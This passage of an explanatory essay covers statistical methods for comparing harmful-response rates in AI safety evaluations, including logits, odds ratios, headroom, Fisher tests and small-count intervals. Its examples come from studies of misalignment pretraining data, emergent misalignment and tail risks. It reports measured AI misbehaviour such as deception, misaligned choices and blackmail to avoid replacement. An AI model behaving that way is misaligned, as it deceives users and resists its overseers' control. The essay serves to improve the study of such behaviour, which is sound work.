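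The baseline position does not explain this asymmetry. The misalignment rate had slightly more room to rise than to fall, and a rise as large as the fall, 2.11 logits, would have taken it to 87%. The rates also stay almost entirely below 50%, where an equal shift in logits should change the rate more on the way up than on the way down. A scale could make the two changes equal only by stretching the six points between 45% and 51% to the width of the 36 points between 9% and 45%, and it is hard to think of a reason to use one.

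Tice and colleagues also tried adding the documents at different times. They trained the models first on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. For some models they added the documents throughout both stages, for some only during midtraining, and for some in a short extra stage at the end. The table gives the results for 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety. Its logit changes are calculated from rates rounded to one decimal place, so one differs slightly from the figure above.

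| Added documents | Misaligned choices | Change in points | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7% | | |
| Misalignment, throughout | 50.8% | +6.1 | +0.24 |
| Misalignment, midtraining only | 67.2% | +22.5 | +0.93 |
| Misalignment, extra stage at the end | 73.5% | +28.8 | +1.23 |
| Alignment, throughout | 9.2% | −35.5 | −2.08 |
| Alignment, midtraining only | 6.0% | −38.7 | −2.54 |
| Alignment, extra stage at the end | 0.9% | −43.8 | −4.49 |

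The alignment documents had a larger effect at all three times, and the gap is wider in logits than in points. For example, when the documents came at the end, the fall was about 1.5 times as large as the rise when measured in points, and 3.6 times as large in logits. The exact logit ratio deserves little weight, because at a rate as close to the floor as 0.9%, small errors in the rate change the logit a lot. But the asymmetry clearly remains after correcting for the baseline.

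The two-option format is one possible cause, because the misalignment documents may have left the 51% model confused and mostly guessing rather than inclined to misbehave. However, the same kind of document took other models to 67% and 73%, so the format did not cap rates at 50%. Guessing pulls rates towards 50% from both above and below, so it would favour the alignment documents only if some models guessed more than others. The 51% model could have guessed on nearly all of the questions, while the 9.2% model can have guessed on at most about 18%, because half of those guesses would have been misaligned. One check would be how often each model changed its choice when the order of the options changed.

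Another explanation is that the baseline model had already read many negative stories about AI. More of them would then add little, while stories about AI systems that face a temptation and behave well would be newer to the model. Tice and colleagues tested part of this idea by removing documents that mentioned AI, along with negative portrayals of other non-human minds. Their filter flagged 9.3% of the web text, and the model trained without the flagged text chose the misaligned option 30.9% of the time, compared with 44.7% for the baseline. So ordinary text about AI seems to push models towards misaligned answers. But the baseline model cannot have been saturated with such material, because misalignment documents had almost four times the effect in logits when they appeared only in midtraining, even though there were about a tenth as many of them. Adding the misalignment documents to the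 filtered training data would test the explanation more directly, because they should have a larger effect there if familiarity is the reason they had so little.

The misalignment rate of the model that saw misalignment documents throughout fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of misalignment documents stayed the same. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this. They also trained each version only once, because of the cost, and their error bars reflect differences between prompt formats, not between training runs. The rise of only six points may therefore be partly a quirk of one run. In a December 2025 version of the study, which added misalignment documents only during midtraining, the rate rose from 41% to 61%. The alignment documents lowered it to 4%, but that model's training data was also filtered, so the filtering may explain part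 of the difference.

The similarity between the documents and the test also matters. For each of the 2,671 questions, Tice and colleagues generated nearly 3,000 documents of each kind about similar scenarios. In a LessWrong discussion of the study, one reader guessed that much of the effect came from this similarity, since more general stories about good AI had worked less well. The reply was that those stories were long and contained far fewer direct descriptions of how an AI should behave. Similarity could make both effects larger, but it does not obviously explain why one is larger than the other. The asymmetry was even greater on 1,503 textbook questions with no matching documents. Misalignment documents throughout training barely changed the rate, from 39.6% to 40.1%, while alignment documents lowered it to 5.9%.

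The same study contains a removable interaction, meaning one that can disappear when the rates are put on a different scale. On the article-based questions, alignment documents lowered the rate from 44.7% to 9.2% with ordinary training data, and from 30.9% to 4.2% with filtered data. The reduction in percentage points was smaller with filtered data (26.7 compared with 35.5), but the reduction in logits was slightly larger (2.32 compared with 2.08). Each method lowered the rate with or without the other, but we can't tell from these four rates whether filtering makes alignment documents more or less effective.

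The ranking of two models also reversed when Tice and colleagues gave their models further training as chat assistants, which included some examples of safe behaviour. Before this training, the model that had seen misalignment documents throughout was worse than the baseline, at 50.8% compared with 44.7%. Afterwards it was better, at 26.9% compared with 34.9%, and it stayed better with each of the three system prompts they tried. The models that saw misalignment documents only late in training remained worse than the baseline, at about 45%. The prompts were worded differently before and after the chat training, but this does not affect the comparisons, because both models in each one answered the same prompts. No order-preserving rescaling can remove the reversal, even with a separate scale for each stage, but a new training run might. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad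 behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

### Smaller gaps near the ceiling

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a similar experiment on a stronger model, about the size of the company's reasoning model o4-mini. The researchers made three versions of a model that had finished its initial training. They trained one on about 340 million tokens of the alignment documents from Tice and colleagues, one on a similar amount of the misalignment documents, and one on neither. All three then had the same training in reasoning, mathematics and coding, with no safety training, and they reasoned before answering the test questions.

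On the multiple-choice questions, the alignment version did best, followed by the baseline and then the misalignment version, as expected. But all three chose the aligned option much more often than the earlier models did, and the gaps between the three were smaller. OpenAI puts the earlier models' scores at about 60% aligned for those trained on misalignment documents and 75% for those trained on alignment documents.

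A ceiling could shrink the gaps this much without any change in the documents' effect. The alignment documents doubled the odds of an aligned answer, from 1.5 (at 60%) to 3 (at 75%). If the misalignment version of a stronger model scored 90%, doubling the odds would bring the alignment version to only 94.7%. If the misalignment version scored 95%, the alignment version would reach 97.4%. The 15-point gap would shrink to about 5 or 2 points, even though the difference in logits stayed the same.

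Later training could also have weakened the effect itself, as it did in the original study at scores far from any ceiling. For the models that saw the documents only in midtraining, the misalignment rates were 67.2% and 6.0% before chat training and 44.6% and 24.2% after it, so the gap fell from 3.5 logits to 0.9. OpenAI's model had a different kind of further training, but there is no reason to assume that the documents' effect would have survived it in full.

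A ceiling explains even less of what happened on OpenAI's other tests. Seven of these evaluated chat responses, for example whether the model deceives users or would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. On five of the seven, the alignment and misalignment versions scored similarly. Scores on every chat test except the blackmail one improved during the reasoning training, so at least early on they were far enough below 100% for a difference to appear.

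On a test of concern for people's long-term well-being, both versions did substantially better than the baseline, and the misalignment version did better than the alignment version. A ceiling can hide a difference between two models but cannot reverse their order. Chance can reverse it when scores are close, and may have done so on the tests where the models acted as agents. The alignment version came first on some of those tests and last on another, and the averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that documents about AI alignment may improve well-being scores whichever choice the AI in the story makes, because they make the topic of alignment more prominent to the model.

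The multiple-choice result remains ambiguous. Testing on harder dilemmas, where the baseline version chooses the misaligned option about half the time, would make it clearer. If the gap between the other two versions grows back to about 15 points, the ceiling was probably hiding it. If the gap stays small, the documents probably had less effect on the stronger model.

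## Differences, ratios, odds and headroom

Percentage points and logits are not the only ways to state an effect. Researchers also report ratios, or the share of the remaining scale that a change has used up, and the choice can decide which of two effects looks larger. Suppose an intervention raises one model's harm rate from 2% to 4% and another's from 40% to 50%. If p is the rate before the intervention and q the rate after it, four common measures give these results:

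| Measure | Formula | 2% to 4% | 40% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in rates | q − p | 2 points | 10 points |
| Ratio of rates | q / p | 2.0 | 1.25 |
| Ratio of odds | [q/(1 − q)] / [p/(1 − p)] | 2.04 | 1.5 |
| Share of headroom | (q − p) / (1 − p) | 0.02 | 0.17 |

Headroom is the distance from the baseline to the end of the scale, which is 98 points for the model that started at 2% and 60 points for the model that started at 40%. The model that started at 40% changed more by difference and by share of headroom, while the other changed more by both ratios. The natural logarithm of the odds ratio equals the change in logits.

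These rankings conflict only because the baselines differ. If two interventions both raise the harm rate of the same model, all four measures put them in the same order, because each measure grows as q grows. The choice of measure matters when researchers compare different models, different behaviours, or a rise with a fall.

### Counting harmful or safe responses

A ratio of rates also depends on whether researchers count harmful or safe answers. When a harm rate rises from 2% to 4%, harmful answers double, but safe answers only fall from 98% to 96%, a ratio of 0.98. For the other model the ratio of safe answers is 0.83, so its change looks larger when researchers count safe answers. The share of headroom always gives the same ordering as counting safe answers, because it equals one minus the ratio of safe answers. The odds ratio avoids this problem, because counting safe answers instead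 of harmful ones only inverts it, from 2.04 to 1/2.04.

Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* with data on blood-pressure drugs. The drugs multiplied the five-year risk of stroke by 0.6 both in people at moderate risk (from 20% to 12%) and in people at mild risk (from 1.5% to 0.9%). But doctors would have to treat about 13 people at moderate risk to prevent one stroke, compared with 167 at mild risk. The ratios for having no stroke would be 1.10 and 1.01, so by that measure the drugs would look almost ineffective.

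In 1958 the physician and biostatistician Mindel Sheps proposed a rule for choosing the denominator when measuring an effect, as *Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2022) explains. A vaccine can only help people who would otherwise catch the disease, so its benefit is naturally measured as a share of those people. Smoking can only kill people who would otherwise have lived, so its harm is naturally measured as a share of them. The rule therefore divides a fall from a baseline rate p by p, and a rise by 1 − p. It assumes that the intervention never has the opposite effect on anyone.

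### Earlier uses of headroom

Dividing by the remaining room is an old idea. Huitfeldt traces the version for harms to the entomologist W. S. Abbott, who in 1925 needed to measure how well insecticides worked when some insects would have died anyway. If 30% of unsprayed insects die and 44% of sprayed ones do, the spray killed 20% of the insects that would have survived (14 of every 70).

The same arithmetic can remove the effect of a judge's false positives. Suppose a judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones. If the true harm rate rises from 0% to 20%, the observed rate rises from 30% to 44%. The difference is 14 points out of 70 points of headroom, a share of 0.20, which is the same share a perfect judge would give. The effect of the false positives cancels at any true baseline, but not if the judge also misses harmful answers.

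Physics teachers know the measure as normalized gain. Richard Hake, who introduced it, gives an example in *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*: a class that improves from 44% to 63% has gained 19 of a possible 56 points, a normalized gain of 0.34. Hake wanted to compare classes that started with different levels of knowledge, and found no correlation between the gain and the starting score. Later studies did find one, so dividing by headroom does not guarantee a fair comparison between different baselines. In *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) concluded from 4,551 students' results that the measure favours groups with high starting scores, though earlier work they cite found the opposite bias. Measurement error may be part of the explanation, because it can make individual gains appear to depend on starting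 scores even when learning does not, as Zu (2026) notes in *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum*.

### The EMERGE benchmark

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, use headroom to measure emergent misalignment, the spread of misbehaviour from narrow training, such as on insecure code, to unrelated prompts. For their benchmark, EMERGE, they fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets that earlier research had linked to the effect. They tested the models on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour they calculated

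(new rate − base rate) / (1 − base rate),

where the base rate is the rate in the model before this fine-tuning. They chose this measure because some behaviours start with much less room to increase than others.

Scores averaged over behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Llama-3.3-70B came second at 0.306, four models scored between 0.197 and 0.236, and Gemma-4-31B scored 0.079. The highest and lowest scores are both hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on capability tests, so damage to the model may account for some of its score. The fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual architecture.

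Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's size and its score. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between size and the severity of emergent misalignment. The two results may be compatible, because emergent misalignment was consistent in only two of the second paper's 12 open models. Both have more than 200 billion parameters, while the largest model in EMERGE has 70 billion.

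Deception increased in all eight models, although by only 0.2 points in Qwen3.8-27B. Many of the deception prompts pressure a model to deny a fact stated in its instructions, and the original models often did so. Domingues and colleagues put the base rates at 46% to 70%, but their full list includes two Gemma models at about 40%. They caution that readers should interpret the deception scores in light of the limited headroom, not as increases from near zero. For example, Gemma-4-31B's deception rate rose by 12 points from a base of 70%, which gives a score of 0.425.

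The effect of the denominator is clearest within a single model. The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The two ratio columns are approximate because they use average rates. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

| Behaviour | Base rate | Difference in points | Ratio of rates | Ratio of odds | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 46.0% | +23.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.446 |
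| Hallucination | 18.1% | +33.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 0.406 |
| Anti-human sentiment | 0.0% | +35.4 | over 700 | over 1,000 | 0.354 |
| Discrimination | 12.3% | +29.2 | 3.4 | 5.1 | 0.333 |
| Abusive content | 0.5% | +30.9 | about 60 | about 90 | 0.311 |
| Dangerous content | 8.2% | +25.7 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 0.275 |
| Sycophancy | 18.7% | +10.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.127 |
| CBRN | 6.5% | +7.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.080 |

Of the eight behaviours, deception increased most as a share of headroom, but it ranks sixth by difference and by odds ratio, and last by ratio of rates. So the claim that fine-tuning affected deception most depends on the measure. The order of the models is more robust, since a simple average of the raw differences over the eight behaviours gives the same order as the headroom scores.

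The choice of measure can change the sign of a comparison. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) compares how much different versions of a model improve from their starting points. For Qwen3.5-9B, the comparison is negative in every configuration when it uses plain gains, but positive when it uses shares of headroom. This can happen when one version starts higher and gains fewer points but closes a larger share of its remaining gap. The paper reports the disagreement as part of its result instead of choosing the more favourable measure.

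### Headroom near the floor

At a base rate of 2%, dividing by 0.98 barely changes the difference, so a rise to 4% scores 0.0204 instead of 0.02. For behaviours that start near zero, the EMERGE score is almost the same as the plain difference and does not correct for the floor effect.

The measure works much worse for falls. If an intervention eliminates the behaviour completely, the score is

(0 − 0.02) / (1 − 0.02) = −0.02.

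The formula makes the greatest possible improvement, a fall from 2% to zero, look negligible and no larger than the harm from doubling the rate. This is because it divides the change by the 98 points available for a rise, although the rate can fall by only 2 points. If the researchers counted safe responses instead, the formula would score the same improvement as +1.

This matters little for EMERGE's main results, which are mostly rises, but it may hide an effect in the controls. For most datasets, Domingues and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, to check that fine-tuning alone did not cause misalignment. They reasonably treat the controls' overall average score, −0.023, as close to zero for this purpose. But the controls' average CBRN score was −0.021 and the average base rate for CBRN was only about 6%, so the rate fell by about 2 points, or roughly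 a third. By the same calculation, the rate of dangerous content fell by about a quarter. Chance may explain some of these falls, but anyone using the scores to look for beneficial training could easily overlook them.

Baker and Jackson (2018), in *A new measure of treatment effect for random-effects meta-analysis*, follow Sheps's rule and divide increases by 1 − p and decreases by p. Their measure runs from −1, when the intervention eliminates the outcome, to +1, when it makes the outcome certain. Swapping harmful and safe responses changes only the measure's sign.

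This fixes the score for complete elimination but makes harmful and helpful effects hard to compare. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, calculate that a fall from 2% to 1% scores −0.5, while a rise from 2% to 4% scores only 0.02. For shifts of one logit in each direction from 2%, the scores are about −0.63 and 0.03. Read as measures of strength, these two scores would make the helpful intervention seem about 19 times as powerful as the harmful one.

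### Predicting the effect at another baseline

Researchers can choose between measures by checking which stays about the same when the baseline changes. Suppose fine-tuning raises the harm rate from 2% to 4% on one set of prompts, and researchers want to predict its effect on harder prompts with a 40% baseline.

| If this stays constant | Predicted harm rate |
|---|---|
| Difference in rates | 42% |
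| Ratio of rates | 80% |
| Ratio of odds | 58% |
| Share of headroom | 41% |

At a baseline of 60%, a constant ratio of rates would predict 120%, which is impossible. The other predictions are possible, and testing the model on the harder prompts would show which is closest.

Medical researchers disagree about which measure should be stable. *Around the EQUATOR With Clin‐STAR*, guidance on systematic reviews in ageing research, recommends the odds ratio when baseline risks vary, but warns that readers often mistake it for a ratio of rates. Huitfeldt and colleagues prefer Sheps's rule. They argue that if a drug harms only people with a particular gene, and the gene is unrelated to their other risks, the drug will harm the same share of otherwise unaffected people in any group where the gene is equally common. No similar mechanism makes the odds ratio stable. The argument is reasonable for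 a drug allergy, but it may not carry over to language models, because fine-tuning can shift a model's behaviour on many prompts at once.

The odds ratio for a whole test can also differ from the odds ratio within each group of prompts, even when every group has the same one. Suppose the baseline harm rate is 10% on half of a test's prompts and 90% on the other half, and an intervention multiplies the odds by 4 in both halves. The rates rise to 30.8% and 97.3%, so the overall rate goes from 50% to 64%. The odds ratio for the whole test is only 1.8, even though it is 4 in each half. Differences do not have this problem, since the overall rise of 14 points is the average of the rises in the two halves.

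### Which measure to report

The difference in rates is still the measure to use for expected harm in deployment, but researchers also need to know how common dangerous requests are. If an intervention adds 2 percentage points to the harm rate on a set of dangerous requests, and one in a thousand real requests is similar, it will cause about 20 more harmful answers per million requests. The ratio of rates alone could not give this number because, as *What's the Risk* points out, a ratio of 2 describes a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% as well as one from 45% to 90%.

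Differences are a poor guide to which intervention works best when baselines vary. *SEDATE* (2026), which intervenes on neurons linked to aggression, reports its largest improvements in models without safety training, where harm rates fell by more than 50 points in several cases. The largest fall for Llama's instruction-tuned version was 14.6 points. A model whose harm rate starts below 50% cannot improve by 50 points, so these figures do not show that the method works better on models without safety training. *Etramp5 as a useful serological marker in children*, a study of a malaria campaign, similarly notes that differences become less useful as a disease becomes rarer, a drawback for a programme that aims to eliminate it.

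Equal shifts in propensity produce unequal differences in rates near the floor. Odds ratios or estimates of the latent trait are therefore a better starting point for questions about mechanism, such as whether harmful training shifts a model's propensity more than helpful training does. Researchers should calculate odds ratios separately for groups of similar prompts. Reporting more than one measure takes little extra space. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* (2026), for example, gives both odds ratios and differences in the rate of unsafe responses.

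Readers also need the raw counts, whatever the measure. *SafeStart* (2026) examines reducing the computation certain models need by activating fewer of their subnetworks, called experts, at a time. Cutting the number of active experts from 8 to 4 doubled the harm rate on plain harmful prompts, from 6 of 472 (1.27%) to 12 of 472 (2.54%). The paper also reports changes on individual prompts, which the totals don't show. Eight prompts switched from a safe answer to a harmful one, and two switched the other way. When the researchers reran the original model unchanged, one prompt switched in each direction.

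## What a handful of harmful responses can show

Raw counts let readers check whether chance alone could explain a difference. The small model in the opening example gave 4 harmful answers to 200 prompts. Suppose a perfect intervention reduces that count to 0, while another intervention raises it to 16. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, detects the increase but not the drop to 0.

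### Why only harm reaches significance

The test starts by assuming that the intervention did nothing. In the perfect case there are 4 harmful answers among 400 in total, and under this assumption each was as likely to turn up before the intervention as after it. The chance that all four turn up before it is

(200/400) × (199/399) × (198/398) × (197/397) = 0.062.

A two-sided test also adds the probability of an equally lopsided result in the other direction, because that would be just as surprising. This gives a p-value of 0.12, the chance of a split at least this uneven if the intervention had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so even an intervention that eliminates every harmful response cannot reach that threshold against a baseline of 4.

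Harmful interventions have no such limit:

| Harmful answers after the intervention (4 in 200 before) | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.38 |
| 12 | 0.07 |
| 13 | 0.04 |
| 16 | 0.01 |

If a team tried many interventions on this model and published only the significant results, every published result would show an increase in harmful responses. The published effects would also tend to be too large, because only a count of 13 or more, over three times the baseline, is significant.

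An intervention that eliminates all harmful answers can reach significance only if the baseline has at least 6 of them. When the true rate is 2%, about 21% of baseline tests will have that many by chance.

Fisher's test is cautious, and less cautious tests put the perfect intervention's drop from 4 harmful answers to 0 near the threshold for statistical significance. The ordinary chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.044, but it relies on an approximation that is poor with so few harmful answers. Even with that test, a drop from 4 to 1 would not be significant. A Bayesian comparison that treats all rates as equally likely beforehand gives a 97% probability that the perfect intervention lowered the rate. So the result is some evidence of improvement, but it can't be used to estimate the size of the improvement with much precision.

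Using the same prompts before and after allows a paired test, which counts only the prompts whose outcome changed. This often helps, but here, if four prompts switch to harmless and none switch the other way, the p-value is still 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. In the SafeStart experiment, eight prompts became harmful and two became harmless. The same method gives a p-value of 0.11, so the doubled harm rate could also be due to chance.

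### How many responses a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a real effect of a given size. For 80% power with a two-sided 5% threshold, the approximate number of responses needed in each arm, meaning before and after the intervention, is

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²,

where p and q are the true rates before and after. The table applies this to an intervention that halves the harm rate.

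| Change in harm rate | Responses per arm | Expected harmful answers at baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 25% | 55 | 28 |
| 10% to 5% | 430 | 43 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 | 46 |
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,670 | 47 |

Fisher's test needs roughly 10% more responses. The last column barely changes at low rates. Detecting a halving of the harmful response rate requires nearly 50 harmful answers in the baseline, however many responses it takes to collect them, and the opening example has four.

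Increases in the rate of harmful responses are also easier to detect than decreases. Detecting a doubling of a 2% rate takes about 1,140 responses per arm, half as many as detecting a halving, although the two changes are almost the same size in logits.

Widely used safety tests are too small to reliably detect differences between low rates of harmful responses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the power of eight test suites to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, had 23% power, and none of the eight reached 80%, even with a more lenient one-sided test. At a baseline of 8%, half of the suites were large enough to reach 80% power.

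### Zero harmful answers and other small counts

If the true harm rate is p, the chance of no harmful answers in n independent responses is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with finding no harmful answers. This limit is about 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. For example, zero harmful answers in 200 responses gives an upper limit of about 1.5%.

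*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, guidance for medical reviewers, recommends the rule of three for samples larger than 30. It also recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for adverse effects. In a safety test, that means asking how many harmful responses the judge misses. For other confidence levels, the exact upper limit on the harmful response rate after zero harmful responses in n is 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error. At 99% confidence, zero harmful responses in 200 is consistent with a rate of up to 2.3%.

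Finding no harmful answers can still be strong evidence if the rates being compared are high enough. In Kaur's calculations, zero harmful answers to 520 prompts favours a true rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 14 to 1. The same result favours 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1, because a model at either rate would probably give no harmful answers (the chance is 59% at a rate of 0.1%).

Sometimes a result is zero only because the experiment had too few trials. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls this an "empty-tail artifact". Its first analysis found no tool failures in any of the 90 test cells at the three rarest failure rates, because the random schedule had too few trials to produce one. On a graph, these zeros look the same as an effect that has disappeared.

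The usual way to calculate a confidence interval fails badly when the observed rate is near zero. It adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed rate, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With no harmful answers, the standard error is zero, so the interval is exactly 0% to 0%, even though 200 responses can't prove that a model is perfectly safe. With one to three harmful answers in 200, the lower limit is negative.

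| Method (95% interval) | 4 in 200 | 0 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 0.1% to 3.9% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0.8% to 5.0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 0.5% to 5.0% | 0% to 1.8% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 0.8% to 5.0% | 0.0% to 1.8% |

The limits for 0 in 200 are a little higher than the rule of three gives, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

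Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true rates. With 100 questions, 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, averaged over true rates from 0% to 100%. Near the floor they do so less often, about 87% of the time for a true rate of 1% and 200 responses, mainly because 13% of such tests find no harmful answers and give an interval containing only 0%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for single rates, and consider the Clopper–Pearson interval and Fisher's test valid but often too cautious.

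Odds ratios, like logits, break down when one count is zero. A common fix adds 0.5 to every count, which gives an odds ratio of 0.11 for 4 against 0. Adding 0.1 instead gives 0.02. The added constant largely determines the result, so the two counts and the interval for each rate are more informative than a ratio.

### When a difference is not significant

Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, warns biologists against reading a non-significant result as a sign that the intervention had no effect, as researchers often do. Halsey notes that an ordinary p-value can only be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect, never for it.

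An equivalence test can support a claim of no meaningful effect. Researchers choose a margin, the smallest change that would matter to them, and check whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within it. Suppose a model gives 4 harmful answers in 200 both before and after an intervention. The interval for the difference runs from about −2.6 to +2.6 percentage points, so the harm rate could have more than doubled. Showing that a 2% rate has changed by no more than one percentage point takes about 3,400 responses per arm, assuming the true rate has not changed at all.

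*PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of careful reporting on a small number of failures. It tested whether chatbots give better answers when they receive a description of the user's state, such as how focused the user is. One version added instructions for adapting to that state. Human raters found safety failures in 6 of 72 cases with the description and instructions, and in 1 of 72 with neither. The difference is 6.9 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to +15.7 and a Fisher p-value of 0.116, which rose to 0.579 after correction for the number of safety comparisons.

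Arroyo Gallego and colleagues describe this as a "sparse observed imbalance" to follow up, and claim neither that the instructions are dangerous nor that they are safe. They are right, because the interval includes both no effect and a very large one. The uncertainty may be greater than the interval reflects, since the test treats all cases as independent and one of the four models produced 8 of the study's 13 failures. They are equally careful with the one model that had no failures in 90 cases, and report an upper limit of 4.0% on its failure rate.

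Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a similar problem in *Phantom Gains*, a study of models trained on their own answers. A test with 10 prompts suggested that this training had lowered a model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 10 points. One prompt going from always refused to never refused is enough to produce that change, and the effect disappeared with 50 prompts. Three replicates gave changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and only the 11.5-point drop was significant. Xu and colleagues therefore reported that any change was smaller than about 11 points, instead of claiming that there was none.

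### Many responses from a few prompts

All these calculations assume independent responses, but repeated answers to one prompt tend to be alike. The usual correction divides the number of responses by the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of responses per prompt and ρ is the correlation between responses to the same prompt. If 200 answers come from 50 prompts with four samples each, and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 2.5. The 200 answers are then worth about 80 independent ones.

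Clustering can also make an increase in harm look statistically significant when it isn't. Suppose that one of the 50 prompts produces all 4 harmful answers before an intervention, and that four prompts produce all 16 afterwards. Comparing the number of harmful answers gives a p-value of 0.01, but comparing the number of prompts that produced them (1 in 50 against 4 in 50) gives 0.36.

Prompts written from the same template can be correlated too. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this with school maths problems. When 100 problems came from 100 templates, a model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between random draws of problems. When they came from 10 templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates raised this to 85%, still too low because ten templates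 give little information about how templates differ. Intervals widened with a correlation estimated from separate pilot data did much better. Four harmful answers in a safety test are likewise too few to estimate ρ reliably.

Published safety figures do not always make clear what they count. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful responses in 4 cases from a set of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the 4 cases are prompts. The rate per prompt is about 1.2%, with an interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. The card does not give the number of harmful responses, so readers cannot work out the rate per response, which matters more to users.

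A few prompts can also account for nearly all of an effect. In *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, Cundy (2025), of the research organisation FAR.AI, tested an explanation for emergent misalignment. The original experiments used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters. The number of parameters depends on a setting called the rank. Cundy proposed that a low rank leaves too little room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training changes the model's general character instead. A very low rank might not leave enough room for that change either, so misalignment should peak at intermediate ranks.

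Cundy fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, three times each. Misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50, but the overall rate was only around 2%. Most of the effect came from two questions, one asking the model for a wish and the other asking for ways to make a quick buck. The model showed little or no misalignment at any rank on most of the other questions, and on some the pattern was different.

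The 54 training runs make it less likely that the peak is a quirk of one run, but they all use the same eight questions. An average of 2% could mean 8% on two questions and zero on the rest. The result may then depend on something peculiar to those two. Cundy acknowledges this and notes that the rule for removing incoherent answers may also have distorted the comparison, because the models that learned the coding task best replied in code more often. Publishing the rate for each question shows whether harmful responses are concentrated in a few questions, and repeating the analysis without the most influential questions shows whether the conclusion depends on them.

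### Choosing prompts or models because they scored zero

Regression to the mean means that extreme scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, because luck contributed to the extreme. A score of zero can only stay the same or rise. Suppose each of 200 prompts has a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer, and a researcher tests the same model twice. The first run gives about 4 harmful answers. In the second run, nearly all of those prompts will look fixed, while about 4 of the other 196 will look newly broken.

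Xu and colleagues found this effect with difficult maths problems. Some earlier research counts a problem as a new ability if a model never solved it before training but solves it at least once afterwards. Xu and colleagues applied this rule to an untrained model, sampling 128 answers per problem twice. In the second run, the model solved 7 of the 25 problems it had never solved in the first, each with a single correct answer, so the rule counted them as new abilities. Requiring two correct answers removed all seven false gains. But over 110 comparisons between runs of the same untrained model, even the stricter rule produced false gains on 5.8% of the problems unsolved in the first run.

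To solve this, they pooled 11 runs of the untrained model, for a total of 1,408 answers per problem, and compared each trained model with this baseline using Fisher's test, correcting for the number of problems tested. When they held out each untrained run in turn and treated it as a trained model, they found no false gains.

Selecting whole models causes the same error. About 13% of models with a true harm rate of 1% will give no harmful answers to 200 prompts. If researchers choose those models for their clean baselines and apply an intervention that does nothing, the average harm rate will appear to rise from 0% to 1%. If they instead choose prompts that the model failed on, the same intervention will appear to help. Researchers can avoid both errors by using one run to select prompts or models and a fresh run to measure the baseline. Retesting an untreated copy alongside the treated one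 also shows how much change to expect from chance.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Two models with the same low score can have different chances of rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when only each model's most predictable answer was counted. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Qwen 64%. Some of these may be false alarms, because even rare errors in judging which answers are harmful add up over that many samples.

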